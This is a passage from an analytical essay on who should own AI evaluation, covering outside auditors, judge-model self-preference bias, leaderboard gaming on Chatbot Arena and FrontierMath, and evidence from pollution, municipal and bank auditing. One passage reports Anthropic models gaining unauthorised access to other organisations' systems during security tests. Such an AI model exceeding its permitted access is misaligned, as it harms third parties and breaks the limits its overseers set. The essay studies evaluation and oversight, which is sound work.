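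Both laws leave the choice of evaluator to the developer. Illinois requires developers to "retain" an auditor, which apparently means they choose and pay the auditor themselves. Charnock and colleagues quote the law as requiring an audit of compliance with the law's own provisions, including a duty to publish a safety framework, so a company with an unambitious framework might pass easily. California will certify evaluators but does not require companies to hire them. A companion law, AB 1405, requires AI auditors to register with the state by 2029. The proposed federal FRONTIER AI Act would go further by requiring large developers to be assessed every six months by organisations licensed through the Department of Commerce.

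These measures mostly concern frontier developers, and Kalkar and colleagues object that this leaves out the companies that use those developers' models. An audit of the model behind the broadband company's assistant would reveal little about whether the assistant gives correct advice on refunds. Kalkar and colleagues argue that a finding should apply only to the version and use that the evaluator examined. But they don't want every AI tool to face an outside evaluation. The same model might need one when an employer uses it to screen job applicants, but not when staff use it to draft emails.

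### The reply from inside

People who favour internal evaluation can argue that outsiders usually report late. METR's review of Anthropic's research automation appeared on 5 November and concerned the models of 15 July, 113 days earlier. That delay is slightly longer than the 110 days that Gomez and colleagues cite as the typical gap between major AI models. A product team can test a change the same afternoon it is made. Continuous embedded assessment would shorten the delay, but the evaluators would still need time to write a report and agree redactions.

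Outsiders also see less. Even Longpre says internal teams have deeper access and a lot of expertise, and he sees the two kinds of evaluation as complementary. The investigators at OpenAI spent six days on an incident but could not question the model, which was its main subject. An employee who had worked on the same systems for a year would have known where to look. Embedded evaluators can learn some of this, but six people cannot learn everything that a large company's staff know.

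Outside evaluators can recommend a fix and later test whether it worked, but only the company can make it. Anthropic accepts that hosting evaluators does not reduce its own responsibility for the safety of its models.

A case from the summer of 2026 supports both sides. In July Anthropic searched about 141,000 records of security tests and found three incidents in which its models had gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) reports that in August, staff collecting records to share with METR discovered that the search had missed some. Those records contained a fourth incident. The company then widened its search to roughly 481 million records and found no others as serious.

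Anthropic's own staff found the fourth incident, informed those affected and ran the larger search, which no outside evaluator could have done alone. But they found the missing records only because they had to hand the records to someone else.

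## How an owner's interests shape metrics and the order of fixes

The case for taking evaluation away from the building team assumes that the team's interests would distort the results. Dismissing cheats might not prevent this, because an honest team that makes one sensible decision at a time may still end up with an evaluation that makes its product look better than it is. The distortion can come from the order in which the team fixes faults, the risk it accepts, the metrics it reports, and the blind spots its judge model shares with the product. The worked numbers below are illustrations, not measurements.

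### Which faults get fixed first

Suppose the broadband company has its judge model check the assistant's answers before customers see them, and holds back any answer the judge flags. Of 1,000 answers, 100 are defective. The judge catches 80 of those and wrongly flags 90 of the 900 good ones.

Each false alarm delays the product team, because someone has to read the answer and clear it. A missed defect doesn't delay the team, and the customer who gets the wrong refund deadline may never find out. When the team sets aside a week to improve the judge, it has 90 false alarms to study and no list of misses, so it makes the judge's instructions less strict.

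| | Original judge | Loosened judge |
|---|---|---|
| Defective answers caught, out of 100 | 80 | 50 |
| Good answers wrongly flagged, out of 900 | 90 | 18 |
| Share of all answers flagged | 17% | 6.8% |
| Share of flags that are right | 47% | 74% |
| Share of all verdicts that are right | 89% | 93% |
| Defects among released answers | 2.4% | 5.4% |

The team could truthfully report that its judge has become more accurate, because a larger share of its verdicts are now right. But the share of defective answers reaching customers has more than doubled, and the team won't discover this unless someone reads answers that the judge passed.

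The change avoids 72 false alarms and lets through 30 more defects. This benefits the company only if a missed defect does less than 2.4 times as much harm as a false alarm. The team has little reason to work out the ratio, since it bears the harm from false alarms and somebody else bears the harm from missed defects.

If a release passes only when the judge flags at most 10 per cent of answers, loosening the judge can turn a fail into a pass.

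People may also look selectively for errors in a benchmark, as the correction of Claude's CORE-Bench score suggested, and benchmarks can contain many errors. In June 2026 the research organisation Epoch AI updated FrontierMath, its benchmark of difficult mathematics problems, to address errors in 42 per cent of the problems. An owner who looked only for errors that lowered a favoured model's score would have found many, though nothing suggests that Epoch made its corrections selectively.

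### How much risk to accept

Owners also differ in how much risk they will accept, even when they agree about what the tests found. Suppose releasing a new version gains the company B, and a failure would cost it L. If the chance of failure is p, the release is worthwhile when B is greater than p × L, so p must be below B/L. With a gain of 1 and a loss of 20, the limit is 5 per cent.

Now suppose the person who sets the limit gets the whole gain but bears only a share s of the loss. She will accept any chance of failure below B/(sL), which is 20 per cent if she bears a quarter of the loss. At a 15 per cent chance of failure, the release is a bad idea because the expected loss is 3 and the gain is only 1, but it looks worthwhile to her because her share of the expected loss is 0.75.

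Changing her rewards would help here, but better tests would not, because she already knows the chance of failure. If she also received only a quarter of the gain, her limit would return to 5 per cent. A company could therefore correct some thresholds by cutting the launch bonus while keeping the same owner.

Moving the decision to another department does little to raise s when the harm would fall on people outside the company, but fines and legal liability can raise it.

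### Which metrics to report

An owner who controls the metrics can also choose which ones to report after seeing the results. Suppose a new version of the assistant is no better than the old one, and the product team tracks five independent metrics, each with a 20 per cent chance of improving by luck. The chance that none improves is 0.8^5, or about 33 per cent, so the team has about a 67 per cent chance of finding at least one improvement it can truthfully report. If the team had chosen one metric beforehand, the chance would have been 20 per cent.

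Researchers run into the same problem when they try several set-ups of a model on one benchmark and report the best score. In the experiments in *Towards Reliable LLM Evaluation* (2026), scores reported this way were consistently too high. This can happen even when the researcher has no preference about which set-up wins, because the highest of several noisy scores tends to overstate how well that set-up performs.

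Metrics also affect what people work on. Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom's *Multitask Principal–Agent Analyses* (1991) models an employee who divides her time among several tasks, some of which her employer can measure better than others. For a flat salary, she will willingly do a certain amount of work on whatever her employer thinks important. Once the employer pays a bonus for a task it can measure, time spent on anything else reduces that bonus, so she shifts her time to the measured task. Holmström and Milgrom concluded that an employer may do better to pay no bonus at all, even for work it can measure well, if other important work is hard to measure. Their best-known example is a teacher who earns more when pupils do well in tests and therefore spends less time encouraging curiosity and creative thinking.

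At the broadband company, the bonus depends on how many customers the assistant handles without human help. Explaining clearly why a customer can't have a refund may not affect that number. If the evaluation doesn't measure how clear the assistant's explanations are, they will probably get worse, because improving them takes time away from work that earns the bonus.

Holmström and Milgrom also suggested putting work that is easy to measure in one job, with strong rewards, and work that is hard to measure in another, with weak ones. Good evaluation is hard to measure, so this supports giving it to people without a launch bonus. These people wouldn't necessarily need a different reporting line. The company could take two members of the product team off the bonus scheme, though their manager would still be on it.

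### Judge models and their relatives

A team that builds its assistant on one developer's model may well use that developer's model as the judge too, because it already has a contract and knows how the model behaves. Several recent experiments suggest that this choice can raise the assistant's score without anyone intending it.

Awuni, Achenie and colleagues (2026), in *Who Judges Matters*, had models from four families (Llama, Qwen, Gemma and Yi) compare answers to 194 prompts. No model judged its own answers, but each judged answers from its own family. To separate bias from answer quality, they compared how different judges treated the same family's answers. Simply counting how often judges chose their own family's answers would have been misleading, since Qwen looked strongly biased on that count largely because it wrote good answers. Every family received more support from its own judge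 than from the others, by between 3.4 and 8.4 percentage points, and by 6.7 overall.

The judges may simply give higher scores to text that is easy for them to predict, and related models tend to write alike. Controlling for predictability reduced the measured family effect by 61 per cent, although that does not prove that predictability caused the effect. The models date from 2024, so newer judges may behave differently.

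Language models used as judges can favour their own answers even when the marking criteria are precise. In *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models*, Pombal, Rei and Martins (2026) used criteria that a computer could check exactly, such as whether an answer contained commas. When an answer failed a criterion, some judges were over 50 per cent more likely to pass it by mistake if they had written it. On HealthBench, a test of medical chatbots with more subjective criteria, GPT-5 scored its own answers about 4 points out of 100 higher than a panel of judges did, after an adjustment for its general leniency. The small model Gemma 4B gave itself nearly 11 extra points, while the Llama models did not strongly favour their own answers.

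Some models are harder on their own work than on other models' work. *Quantifying and Mitigating Self-Preference Bias of LLM Judges* (Yang, Hu and colleagues, 2026) tested 20 models on pairs of answers that two other AI models had rated as about equally good. Eight favoured their own answers, nine favoured other models' answers, and three showed almost no bias. When each pair was shown in both orders, LongCat-Flash-Chat chose its own answer both times in 74 per cent of cases. When neither answer was its own, it chose a given answer both times in only 43 per cent. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had the opposite bias, with figures of 19 and 42 per cent. Yet when Pombal and colleagues had Claude Sonnet 4.5 check code, it was 1.78 times as likely to overlook its own failures as those of unrelated models. A company therefore needs to test a judge on the work it will mark and can't rely on its general reputation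 for fairness.

The evidence from health care is mixed too. In *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026), every model that judged medical answers ranked its own answers higher than the outside judges did, even Qwen, whose answers ranked first in fewer than 1 per cent of judgements. Hiding which model had written each answer removed only about 8 per cent of the bias. *CAREBench* (2026), a test of child safety, reports that judges were modestly more lenient towards models from their own family.

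In *aipsy-judge*, Keeman and Keeman (2026) found a much larger effect in one judge of mental-health conversations. On a five-point scale, Gemini scored its own messages almost a full point higher than GPT-5 and Claude scored them, while GPT-5 and Claude each scored their own messages slightly low. But the published averages imply that Gemini also scored the other two companies' messages about 0.56 points higher than the other judges did, so the extra it gave its own messages was probably nearer 0.4. Keeman and Keeman have developed a competing judge, which gives them some interest in finding faults with the others.

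AI judges' preference for their own writing seems real, but it is often small and varies with the task. *A Shared Taste for Model-Written Text* (2026) reanalysed one set of experiments and found that the models shared a strong preference for AI-written text, but had no detectable extra preference for their own. If judges share this preference, using one from another developer won't correct it, and the company will still need people to mark some of the answers.

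We can learn little about ownership itself from these experiments, because the broadband company's risk department would get the same inflated score if it used the same judge. Ownership matters more to whether anyone notices the inflation, since a product team has no obvious reason to investigate a judge that scores its product highly. Some fixes are available to any owner. In Pombal and colleagues' experiments, a majority vote among judges from five families reduced the bias without eliminating it. Yang and colleagues reduced it by 31.5 per cent on average by having judges compare answers separately on qualities such as accuracy and clarity.

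### Private testing on Chatbot Arena

Chatbot Arena is a public ranking of AI models, with scores based on visitors' votes. Each visitor types a request, reads answers from two unnamed models and votes for the better one. Model developers don't own the ranking, but they have controlled an important decision affecting it, because they could test unreleased models privately and choose which to release.

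*The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) examined about two million head-to-head contests between models on Chatbot Arena. It identified 27 private variants that Meta tested shortly before releasing Llama 4 in April 2025, and 10 that Google tested. Developers did not have to publish the scores of variants they dropped. Several of the researchers worked at Cohere, whose models compete on the same leaderboard.

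They also tried the practice themselves. They submitted two identical copies of a Cohere model, which scored 1,052 and 1,069, with four other models ranked between them. Two different versions of a larger model scored 1,059 and 1,097, with nine models in between. A developer that published only the better result would have gained several places each time, even though the two models in the first case were identical.

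Arena, the organisation that runs the site, replied that the margins of error around the identical copies' scores overlapped, so the gap was ordinary noise. That is true, but it doesn't answer the complaint that developers could benefit from noise. Arena's stronger reply was that, by its own analysis, choosing the best of 50 variants after 3,000 votes adds about 11 points, and that this advantage fades as new visitors vote on the released model. It also said that any developer could test privately, and that it had tested nine unreleased models for Cohere since the start of 2025.

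Singh and colleagues' simulations showed much larger gains, but Arena objected that these depended on how much variation the researchers had assumed. The paper is also inconsistent, giving a gain of about 100 points from 10 variants in one place and about 50 from 20 in another. The experiments with real submissions are better evidence, although there were only two.

New votes can correct a lucky score, but they don't remove the advantage of fitting a model to voters' tastes. Meta's Llama 4 entry was a version customised to appeal to them. In a statement reproduced by Willison (2025), the organisers said Meta should have made this clearer and that they were adding the publicly available version to the ranking. Yann LeCun, Meta's departing chief AI scientist, later told the Financial Times that the Llama 4 results were "fudged a little bit". According to The Decoder's *You certainly don't tell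 a researcher like me what to do*, he said the team had used different models for different benchmarks. That goes beyond the honest bias considered so far, and was possible because the developer chose which model to use for each test.

Much of the luck in rankings arises without private testing. The leading model on a benchmark has usually been lucky, so its score tends to exceed its true ability. In *SOTA or Luck?*, Xu, Thomadsen and colleagues (2026) estimated this excess at between 0.09 and 3.86 percentage points across 14 benchmarks. On SWE-bench Verified, a programming test, the two leaders' score of 79.2 per cent was probably 0.9 points too high. To check their method, they ranked models on half of a benchmark's tasks and scored them again on the other half. Their correction cut the average error in the winner's score from 2.38 points to 0.73.

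Many differences in rank mean very little, even without hidden variants. *How Sensitive Are LLM Leaderboard Claims to Hidden Model Selection?* (Yang and Chen, 2026) examined 394 claims that a model on another ranking, the Open LLM Leaderboard, was better than a neighbouring model from a different developer. Ordinary sampling error alone left 391 of them without statistical support. The paper also calculated that testing 27 closely related variants might give a developer only as many chances of a lucky result as testing between 5 and 19 unrelated ones, because related models tend to make the same mistakes.

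Meta's choice of which model version to enter in Chatbot Arena shows the influence of ownership. Selecting the top score inflates it, and this would happen even if an impartial university ran the contest. But a developer that controls what it publishes can deliberately add to that inflation.

### OpenAI's rights over FrontierMath

OpenAI had more direct rights over FrontierMath. Epoch AI's *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark* explains that OpenAI commissioned 300 of the problems and owns them. OpenAI could see the problems and their solutions, except for 50 that Epoch held back. It was therefore paying for, and could partly read, a test that people would use to compare its models with competitors' models.

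In a LessWrong discussion titled *FrontierMath was funded by OpenAI*, Epoch conceded that its contract had limited what it could say, and that it should have insisted on being open with the mathematicians who contributed problems. It also said that OpenAI had agreed verbally not to train models on the material.

Outsiders had no way to check a verbal agreement, so they might doubt even an honest score, although none of this shows that OpenAI's access changed one. The 50 reserved problems were a better safeguard, because Epoch could compare a model's results on them with its results on the problems OpenAI had seen.

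However, fifty problems can reveal only a large difference. If a model would normally solve a quarter of the problems in either set, luck could easily make its scores on the two sets differ by up to about 13 percentage points, so a small advantage from having seen the problems would be indistinguishable from chance. Epoch now discloses OpenAI's funding and exclusive access to part of the benchmark, so readers can at least take this into account.

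### Facebook's responsible-AI team

Karen Hao's article *How Facebook got addicted to spreading misinformation* (MIT Technology Review, 2021) gives the clearest example of an owner's interests deciding what gets fixed. Facebook's responsible-AI team had built a tool that checked whether a model was equally accurate for different groups of users, but the product teams did not have to use it. Staff pay still depended on engagement and growth. Facebook tested new models on a small share of its users and discarded those that reduced likes, comments and other engagement too much.

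Hao also interviewed a former researcher whose group found that people who engaged with melancholy posts could see more and more negative material. The group proposed that Facebook stop optimising for engagement alone for these users, but managers hesitated. Hao reported that employees learned to drop projects that met resistance, because their pay and appraisals depended on completing projects. A Facebook spokesperson said she could find no documentation of the proposal.

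In this account, the responsible-AI team owned a test, but product managers owned the metric that decided whether a model survived, and that metric determined which problems were worth working on. Nobody had to falsify a measurement for this to happen. Holmström and Milgrom's model predicts this pattern. The account rests largely on interviews, though, and Facebook's executives disputed the article's conclusions. The Information reported in 2023 that the company, by then called Meta, had broken up the team and moved most of its members to generative AI products.

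### Evaluators who flag too much

An evaluator who isn't responsible for delivering the product may have the opposite bias. Suppose the broadband company gives the judge to a risk analyst who gets the blame for missed defects but doesn't have to deal with false alarms. She makes the instructions stricter, and the judge catches 95 of the 100 defective answers but wrongly flags 300 of the 900 good ones. Defects among released answers fall from 2.4 per cent to 0.8 per cent. But the judge now flags almost 40 per cent of all answers, with 14 extra false alarms for each additional defect it catches.

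The threshold calculation gives the same result. If the analyst receives a twentieth of the gain from a release and bears a quarter of the loss from a failure, her limit is a 1 per cent chance of failure, compared with 5 per cent for the company. She would block a version with a 3 per cent chance of failure, although the company would gain 1 from releasing it, against an expected loss of 0.6. If she gained nothing from releases, she would have no reason to allow any that might fail.

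Too many flags can also make the product less safe, because people start to ignore them, as they did at OANDA. But OANDA's developers had written the tests that raised these flags themselves, so the case doesn't show that separate evaluators raise more false alarms.

Over-flagging is sometimes the right choice. The judges that Keeman and Keeman studied tended to raise too many alarms about whether a person was in crisis, but many unnecessary checks are worth making if the alternative is to overlook someone who may harm themselves. The right balance depends on how much harm each kind of mistake does, and an owner who bears the consequences of only one kind will tend to get the balance wrong.

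### Remedies that need no new owner

Some of these biases respond to fairly simple rules, which a company can adopt without changing who owns the evaluation.

Choosing metrics before the test stops an owner from picking one afterwards because it happened to look good. *Escaping AI's Measurement Trap*, by Gasser, Mayer-Schönberger and Marco, cites a medical example, the US Food and Drug Administration's guidance on AI devices, which calls for a plan of how a device will change and how the maker will check each change. The paper also recommends using several metrics, because a single score can hide a loss of safety behind a gain in something else. That works only if the owner has to publish all of them, since otherwise each extra metric is another chance to find a flattering one.

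Held-out tests address the problem of products tuned to familiar questions. *LLM Olympiad* (2026) proposes a sealed examination whose organisers publish the tasks and scoring programs only after the results. Yang and Chen suggest asking developers how many variants they tried and whether they fixed the list before seeing any results, and then possibly testing the winner on new questions. Singh and colleagues would go further by requiring every score to be published permanently and limiting private variants to perhaps three at a time. Arena has not gone that far. Its policy as of April 2026, *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation*, still allows several private variants, but marks a privately tested model's score as preliminary until enough people have voted on the released version.

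The third rule is to record every change to the judge. Arena has kept a public log of changes to its ranking method since July 2025. Keeman and Keeman fixed their judge's instructions and gave them a digital fingerprint that would reveal any alteration. The broadband company couldn't freeze its judge for long, because its refund policy changes. It could run the old and new versions of the judge on the same answers, already marked by the refunds adviser, and record the false alarms and misses. For the loosened judge, that record would show misses rising from 20 to 50. The adviser should also read a random sample of answers that the judge passed. In a sample of 200, she would expect about five defects under the original judge and about eleven under the loosened one.

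These rules would also help with an over-cautious evaluator, since the same record would show the risk analyst's false alarms rising from 90 to 300. But someone has to read the record and be able to object. Gasser and colleagues recommend that metrics expire unless someone periodically confirms that they still work. They also recommend involving several evaluators with different incentives, which already gives someone other than the owner a share of the decision.

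Fixed rules are least useful for setting the risk threshold, because a limit written down in advance can still be wrong. A product team that bears a quarter of the loss could announce its 20 per cent limit a year ahead, test the assistant on sealed questions and log every change to the judge, and still accept four times as much risk as it should.

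## Evidence on whom evaluators answer to

Rules about metrics and judge models do not change evaluators' boss, pay or reasons to please somebody. A company can also change whom evaluators answer to, which may mean changing who appoints them, who pays them or who receives their report. At the broadband company, the product team might choose a reviewer for the assistant's refund advice, pay her from its own budget and read her report first. The company could give any one of these rights to the risk committee and leave the other two with the product team.

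People who call for independent evaluators often want to move all three rights. Some are much easier to move than others, so it would be useful to know which ones matter. Most of the measured evidence concerns people who check factories, town budgets, company accounts and banks, and few studies changed only one of these rights at a time.

| Evaluators | What differed between the groups |
|---|---|
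| Pollution auditors in India | Who paid and who appointed, along with checks on the auditors' work and, later, a bonus for accuracy |
| Auditors of Italian towns | Who appointed |
| Accountants in the United States | Which client had hired them |
| Internal auditors | Who received the report |
| Bank risk officers | Who received the report, or how strong and independent the risk department was |

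### Pollution auditors in Gujarat

Since 1996 the Indian state of Gujarat has required its more polluting factories to submit a yearly audit by an outside firm. Each factory chose and paid its own auditor, who measured pollution on three visits a year and reported to the factory and the state regulator. The regulator certified audit teams, could strike off those who cheated, and barred a firm from auditing the same plant more than three years running. But factories reported paying about 24,000 rupees for an audit, when proper measurements at a typical textile plant would have cost roughly 40,000, so many auditors were evidently not taking all the measurements.

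Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, worked with the regulator to try something different. Their sample was 473 plants around the cities of Ahmedabad and Surat. They chose about half at random for a new system, which ran for two years:

1. A lottery assigned each plant an auditor, whom it had to use.
2. A central fund paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees, enough to cover the work and leave a small profit.
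3. Engineering colleges made unannounced visits to repeat a random 20 per cent of the auditors' readings, usually within a couple of weeks.
4. In the second year, pay depended on how closely an auditor's readings matched the colleges'. The more accurate half earned 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

The other plants kept the old system. Towards the end of the study, the colleges also made surprise visits to a sample of those plants, so the researchers could compare reported and actual pollution under both systems.

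Audit reports under the old system were very inaccurate. For soot and dust from boiler chimneys, auditors reported 7 per cent of plants above the legal limit, while the colleges found 59 per cent above it. Auditors reported 73 per cent of plants just under the limit (75 to 100 per cent of it), while the colleges found only 19 per cent in that range. Across all pollutants, auditors falsely reported about 29 per cent of readings as legal.

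The new system cut false reports of compliance by 23 percentage points, or about 80 per cent, but did not end them. Auditors still placed 39 per cent of plants just under the limit for soot and dust, compared with 14 per cent in the colleges' readings.

Some audit firms worked under both systems at once, so Duflo and colleagues could check whether the improvement came from auditors becoming more honest or from better auditors joining the new system. Readings from the same firms were 18 percentage points less likely to show compliance at plants in the new system than at plants in the old one. When the comparison also adjusted for each plant's actual pollution, the difference was in the same direction but not statistically significant.

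About six months after the last audits, plants in the new system also polluted less than the others, by an average of 0.21 standard deviations. Most of this reduction came from cleaner waste water, and the change in air pollution was small enough to be due to chance. The share of readings within the legal limit hardly changed, because the dirtiest plants made most of the cuts. These plants also had the most to fear from an honest report, since the regulator threatened closure or cut off the power in more than 70 per cent of cases where pollution exceeded ten times the limit, but in fewer than 10 per cent of cases where it was less than one and a half times the limit.

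The average depends partly on a few very dirty plants in the old system. Capping the top 1 per cent of readings reduces the estimate to 0.11 standard deviations, though the researchers give good reasons for thinking the extreme readings were genuine. About three plants in ten submitted no audit in a given year under either system, and two years is too short to know whether the colleges would eventually have colluded with the auditors. The evidence is still unusually strong, because few studies of evaluators have both a random comparison and an independent measurement of the truth.

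### Why no single part gets the credit

Every plant in the new system got the lottery, the central payment and the back-checks together, so the experiment cannot show how much each contributed. The sample was too small to test them separately. Duflo and colleagues also argue that each part depends on the others. If plants could still choose their auditors, auditors with a reputation for leniency would still win work. A pooled fund for AI evaluators has the same weakness if it lets the developer choose the evaluator. Without back-checks, an auditor could take the higher fee and still accept a bribe. If the fee did not cover the cost of measurements, an assigned auditor would still lose money by taking them.

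When the accuracy bonus began, reported pollution at plants in the new system jumped by 0.26 standard deviations relative to its earlier trend. But every auditor in the new system became eligible for the bonus at the same time, so something else that changed that season could explain the jump. There was also tentative evidence that an audit firm reported more accurately on plants in the old system if the colleges had recently rechecked one of its clients there.

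Both clues suggest that checking the evaluator's work matters, perhaps as much as changing who pays for it. If so, the broadband company could get some of the benefit without changing its reporting lines. It could have the refunds adviser re-mark a random fifth of the conversations the reviewer has marked, and tie part of the reviewer's pay to how often the two agree. This would work only if the adviser had no stake in the result.

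The experiment offers no evidence about who should receive the report, because the regulator received it under both systems.

### Separating payment from appointment

Evidence from credit ratings comes closer to isolating the effect of payment. Duflo and colleagues cite a study by Strobl and Xia of two agencies that rated the same companies, one paid by those companies and the other by investors. Their ratings differed more when the company-paid agency plausibly had more business at stake, as one would expect if payment affects ratings, although the agencies could also differ in other ways.

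A second study they cite, by Griffin and Tang, compared two teams at a single rating agency, so it is closer to the question of who should own evaluation inside a company. The internal surveillance team judged complex debt products more accurately than the more commercially minded team that issued the ratings, and the gap between their judgements predicted later downgrades. Separating evaluators from the people who deal with customers may therefore help even when both groups work for the same company.

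A reform in Italy made it possible to test the effect of how auditors are appointed. Every Italian town must have its budget audited, and mayors used to control the choice of auditor, who served three years and could serve a second term. In August 2011, during the European debt crisis, the national government replaced the mayors' choice with a random draw from a list of accountants. National rules kept auditors' fees within narrow bands before and after the change. Towns switched between 2012 and 2015, as their existing auditors' terms ran out, so researchers could compare towns that had switched with those still waiting.

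The draw broke up old relationships. Vannutelli (2022), in *From Lapdogs to Watchdogs*, reports that the share of auditors who lived in the town they audited fell from 31 per cent to less than 1 per cent, and the share who had the same surname as a local politician fell from 7 per cent to 1 per cent. Reappointments fell from 57 per cent to 1 per cent. Using data on 5,603 towns, she found that budget surpluses rose by 8 per cent and debt repayments by 9 per cent. Local property tax revenue rose by more than 20 per cent, mainly because towns collected the tax from more of the people who owed it.

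The effects were stronger in towns where the outgoing auditor was in a first term and could hope for a second. They also came mainly from towns whose new auditor lived at least an hour away. So the hope of reappointment and local friendships probably both made the old auditors more lenient. Mayors seem to have noticed the difference, since in December 2019 large towns won back the right to choose the head of their audit committees.

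But Barone, Conti and colleagues (2020) found in *Auditors' Conflict of Interest* that, after the same reform, reported surpluses fell and towns were more likely to show signs of financial distress. They concluded that randomly drawn auditors had made the accounts more honest, exposing problems that mayors had hidden.

The two studies defined a surplus differently and compared different towns. Vannutelli left out money from other levels of government and interest on debt, while Barone and colleagues included them. Barone and colleagues also used a comparison group of towns in regions that had kept the old system. Vannutelli rejected that comparison because those regions set their own budget rules. These differences may explain the disagreement. But if a higher surplus shows that auditors are enforcing discipline and a lower one that they are exposing the true state of a town's finances, almost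 any result would count in favour of the reform.

Barone and colleagues looked for direct signs of false accounting. In many sets of genuine figures, about 30 per cent of the numbers begin with a 1, and larger first digits are progressively rarer. This pattern is known as Benford's law, and invented figures often break it. The reform had no effect on how well the accounts fitted the pattern in Italy as a whole, though the fit improved in the centre and south. Nobody rechecked the accounts themselves. The Italian evidence shows that the choice of auditor matters to town finances, but it is therefore much weaker than the evidence from Gujarat on whether auditors became more truthful.

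### Bias that evaluators don't notice

Many of Gujarat's auditors must have known that they were inventing readings, but an evaluator can also slant a judgement while sincerely believing it. Moore, Tetlock and colleagues (2006) call this "moral seduction" in *Conflicts of Interest and the Case of Auditor Independence*. They argue that professionals often do not realise how far a conflict of interest has compromised them.

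Moore, Tanlu and Bazerman (2010), in *Conflict of interest and the intrusion of bias*, tested whether auditors' judgements depend on whom they work for, using 139 auditors from one of the four largest accounting firms. Each read five cases that accounting rules did not clearly settle. Half read that the company had hired them as its auditor, and half that they worked for an investor considering buying into it. Nine people withdrew their answers. Those working for the company approved its accounting 29 per cent of the time, compared with 21 per cent for those working for the investor.

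The gap is modest, a little over a third of a standard deviation, but a few words in a questionnaire produced it, with no real client or fee. The auditors also had reasons to guard against bias. They had recently left Arthur Andersen, which had shut down after a conviction for obstructing justice, and the title of the consent form mentioned auditor independence and bias. Real clients might therefore have a larger effect. The experiment does not show which part of working for a company causes the bias, since whoever hires an auditor usually also pays her and reads her report.

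In a second experiment, 112 people who were not professional auditors worked in groups of four, as the buyer and seller of a company and an agent for each. The agents first advised their clients openly. Each agent then gave a valuation that only the experimenter would see, and earned $3 if it was within $3 million of an expert panel's figure of $14 million. Sellers' agents valued the company at $17.6 million on average and buyers' agents at $9.8 million.

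Agents on a flat fee were biased too, so a flat fee is not enough to make people impartial. Giving agents a share of the client's gains, or the hope of future work, made no significant difference to their private valuations. However, there were only 56 agents across six conditions, so the experiment could easily have missed a moderate effect of pay. Buyers' agents thought their role had lowered their valuations by an average of $0.13 million, but their valuations were $4.2 million below the experts'.

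A third experiment varied how well agents knew their clients, with every agent receiving a flat fee. Agents who never met their clients favoured them by $1.4 million, compared with $3.5 million for the others, but this difference could be due to chance.

If Moore and colleagues are right, paying the broadband company's reviewer from another budget may achieve little while she still thinks of the product team as her client. Threatening to punish bias would not help much either, because she would not think the threat applied to her. The best evidence against this view comes from Gujarat, where the same firms reported quite differently when their incentives changed. But it is easier to stop people inventing a soot reading than to stop them giving a client the benefit of the doubt in a hard case.

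### Reporting to the audit committee

In an experiment reported in *Internal audit reporting lines, fraud risk decomposition, and assessments of fraud risk*, Norman, Rose and Rose (2010) asked 172 experienced internal auditors to assess the risk of fraud. They varied how high the risk was and whether the report would go to management or to the board's audit committee. Auditors gave lower ratings when they were reporting to the committee, although one might expect them to be franker with the board because answering to it usually gives them stronger formal protection.

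The auditors thought reporting a high rating to the committee was riskier for them personally than reporting it to management, and Norman and colleagues concluded that this led them to lower their ratings. Going to the committee may feel riskier because it exposes managers whom the auditor deals with every week and may need for information or a promotion, while warning a manager gives him a chance to fix the problem quietly. The directors may also ask why the auditor did not find the problem sooner.

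The experiment used imagined cases, and an auditor who had worked with a committee for years might trust it more. The result is still a serious problem for the simple view that reporting to the board makes people speak freely. Norman and colleagues also tried breaking the assessment into parts, but this did not bring the expected benefits either.

*Internal audit involvement in Enterprise Risk Management* (Stewart, de Zwaan and Subramaniam, 2009) describes an experiment in which a strong relationship with the audit committee made no difference to Australian internal auditors' willingness to report.

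Earlier research is more favourable. Eller (2014), in *Can Using the Internal Audit Function as a Training Ground for Management*, reviews it and finds general support for reporting to the audit committee. But much of that research consists of surveys and interviews, and some of it measures how other people see auditors. In one survey, bank loan officers thought an internal audit department gave less protection against false accounts if it reported to management. This matters for a company that needs to reassure lenders, but it does not show that reporting to management changed what the auditors reported.

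Some companies use internal audit as a training post for future managers. In Eller's experiment, internal auditors were less likely to report a fraud to their superior when the company was grooming them for management. The size of the fraud, either 1 per cent or 30 per cent of the company's net income, made no difference.

Career incentives can also encourage people to speak up. Eller describes an experiment by Xu and Ziegenfuss in which 185 internal auditors were more likely to report fraud if the company offered whistleblowers cash or a long-term employment contract. This evidence suggests that the broadband company should ask who receives its reviewer's reports, what happens to her after an unfavourable one, and where she hopes to work next. If the best-paid jobs are in the product team, she has a reason to stay on good terms with that team, whoever her boss is.

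### Bank risk officers in the financial crisis

The 2007–2008 financial crisis showed which banks had taken too much risk, so researchers could test whether banks with powerful risk officers had fared better. *Risk management, corporate governance, and bank performance in the financial crisis* (Aebi, Sabato and Schmid, 2012) examined up to 372 American banks. Banks whose chief risk officer reported directly to the board did better in the crisis on measures including shareholder returns.

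Ellul and Yerramilli (2010), in *Stronger Risk Controls, Lower Risk*, used details of how the 74 largest listed American bank holding companies organised risk management to build an index of its strength and independence. Banks that scored highly in 2006 had bought fewer of the mortgage-backed securities that later caused trouble. In the later *Journal of Finance* version, which covers 1995 to 2010, they found that high-scoring banks had fewer bad loans and a lower risk of extreme losses.

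Cautious banks may be more likely to choose strong risk officers, which makes it hard to isolate the officers' effect. A chief executive who dislikes risk may have the risk officer report to the board and also refuse to buy risky mortgages, in which case the effect of the chief executive's caution is wrongly attributed to the officer. A bank may also strengthen its risk department because it has already taken on too much risk, which can make strong risk officers look less effective than they are.

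Ellul and Yerramilli compared each bank with itself from 2000 to 2008, which removes the effect of any difference between banks that stays the same, such as a long tradition of caution. The result held when they also controlled for the chief executive's pay incentives and for the possibility that risk and risk controls influence each other. A change of strategy is harder to rule out. If a new chief executive arrived in 2004, strengthened the risk department and sold the mortgages, the bank would look like evidence that strong risk officers reduce risk, even if the officer had not influenced any decision.

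Many large banks had a board risk committee before the Dodd-Frank Act made one compulsory for bank holding companies with more than $10 billion in assets. In *Why do bank boards have risk committees?*, Stulz, Tompkins and colleagues (2021) concluded that setting up such a committee did not reduce a bank's risk on average. They argue that a committee can still be valuable, for instance because a bank may want to take the right risks rather than fewer of them. But a company cannot assume that a new board committee will make it safer.

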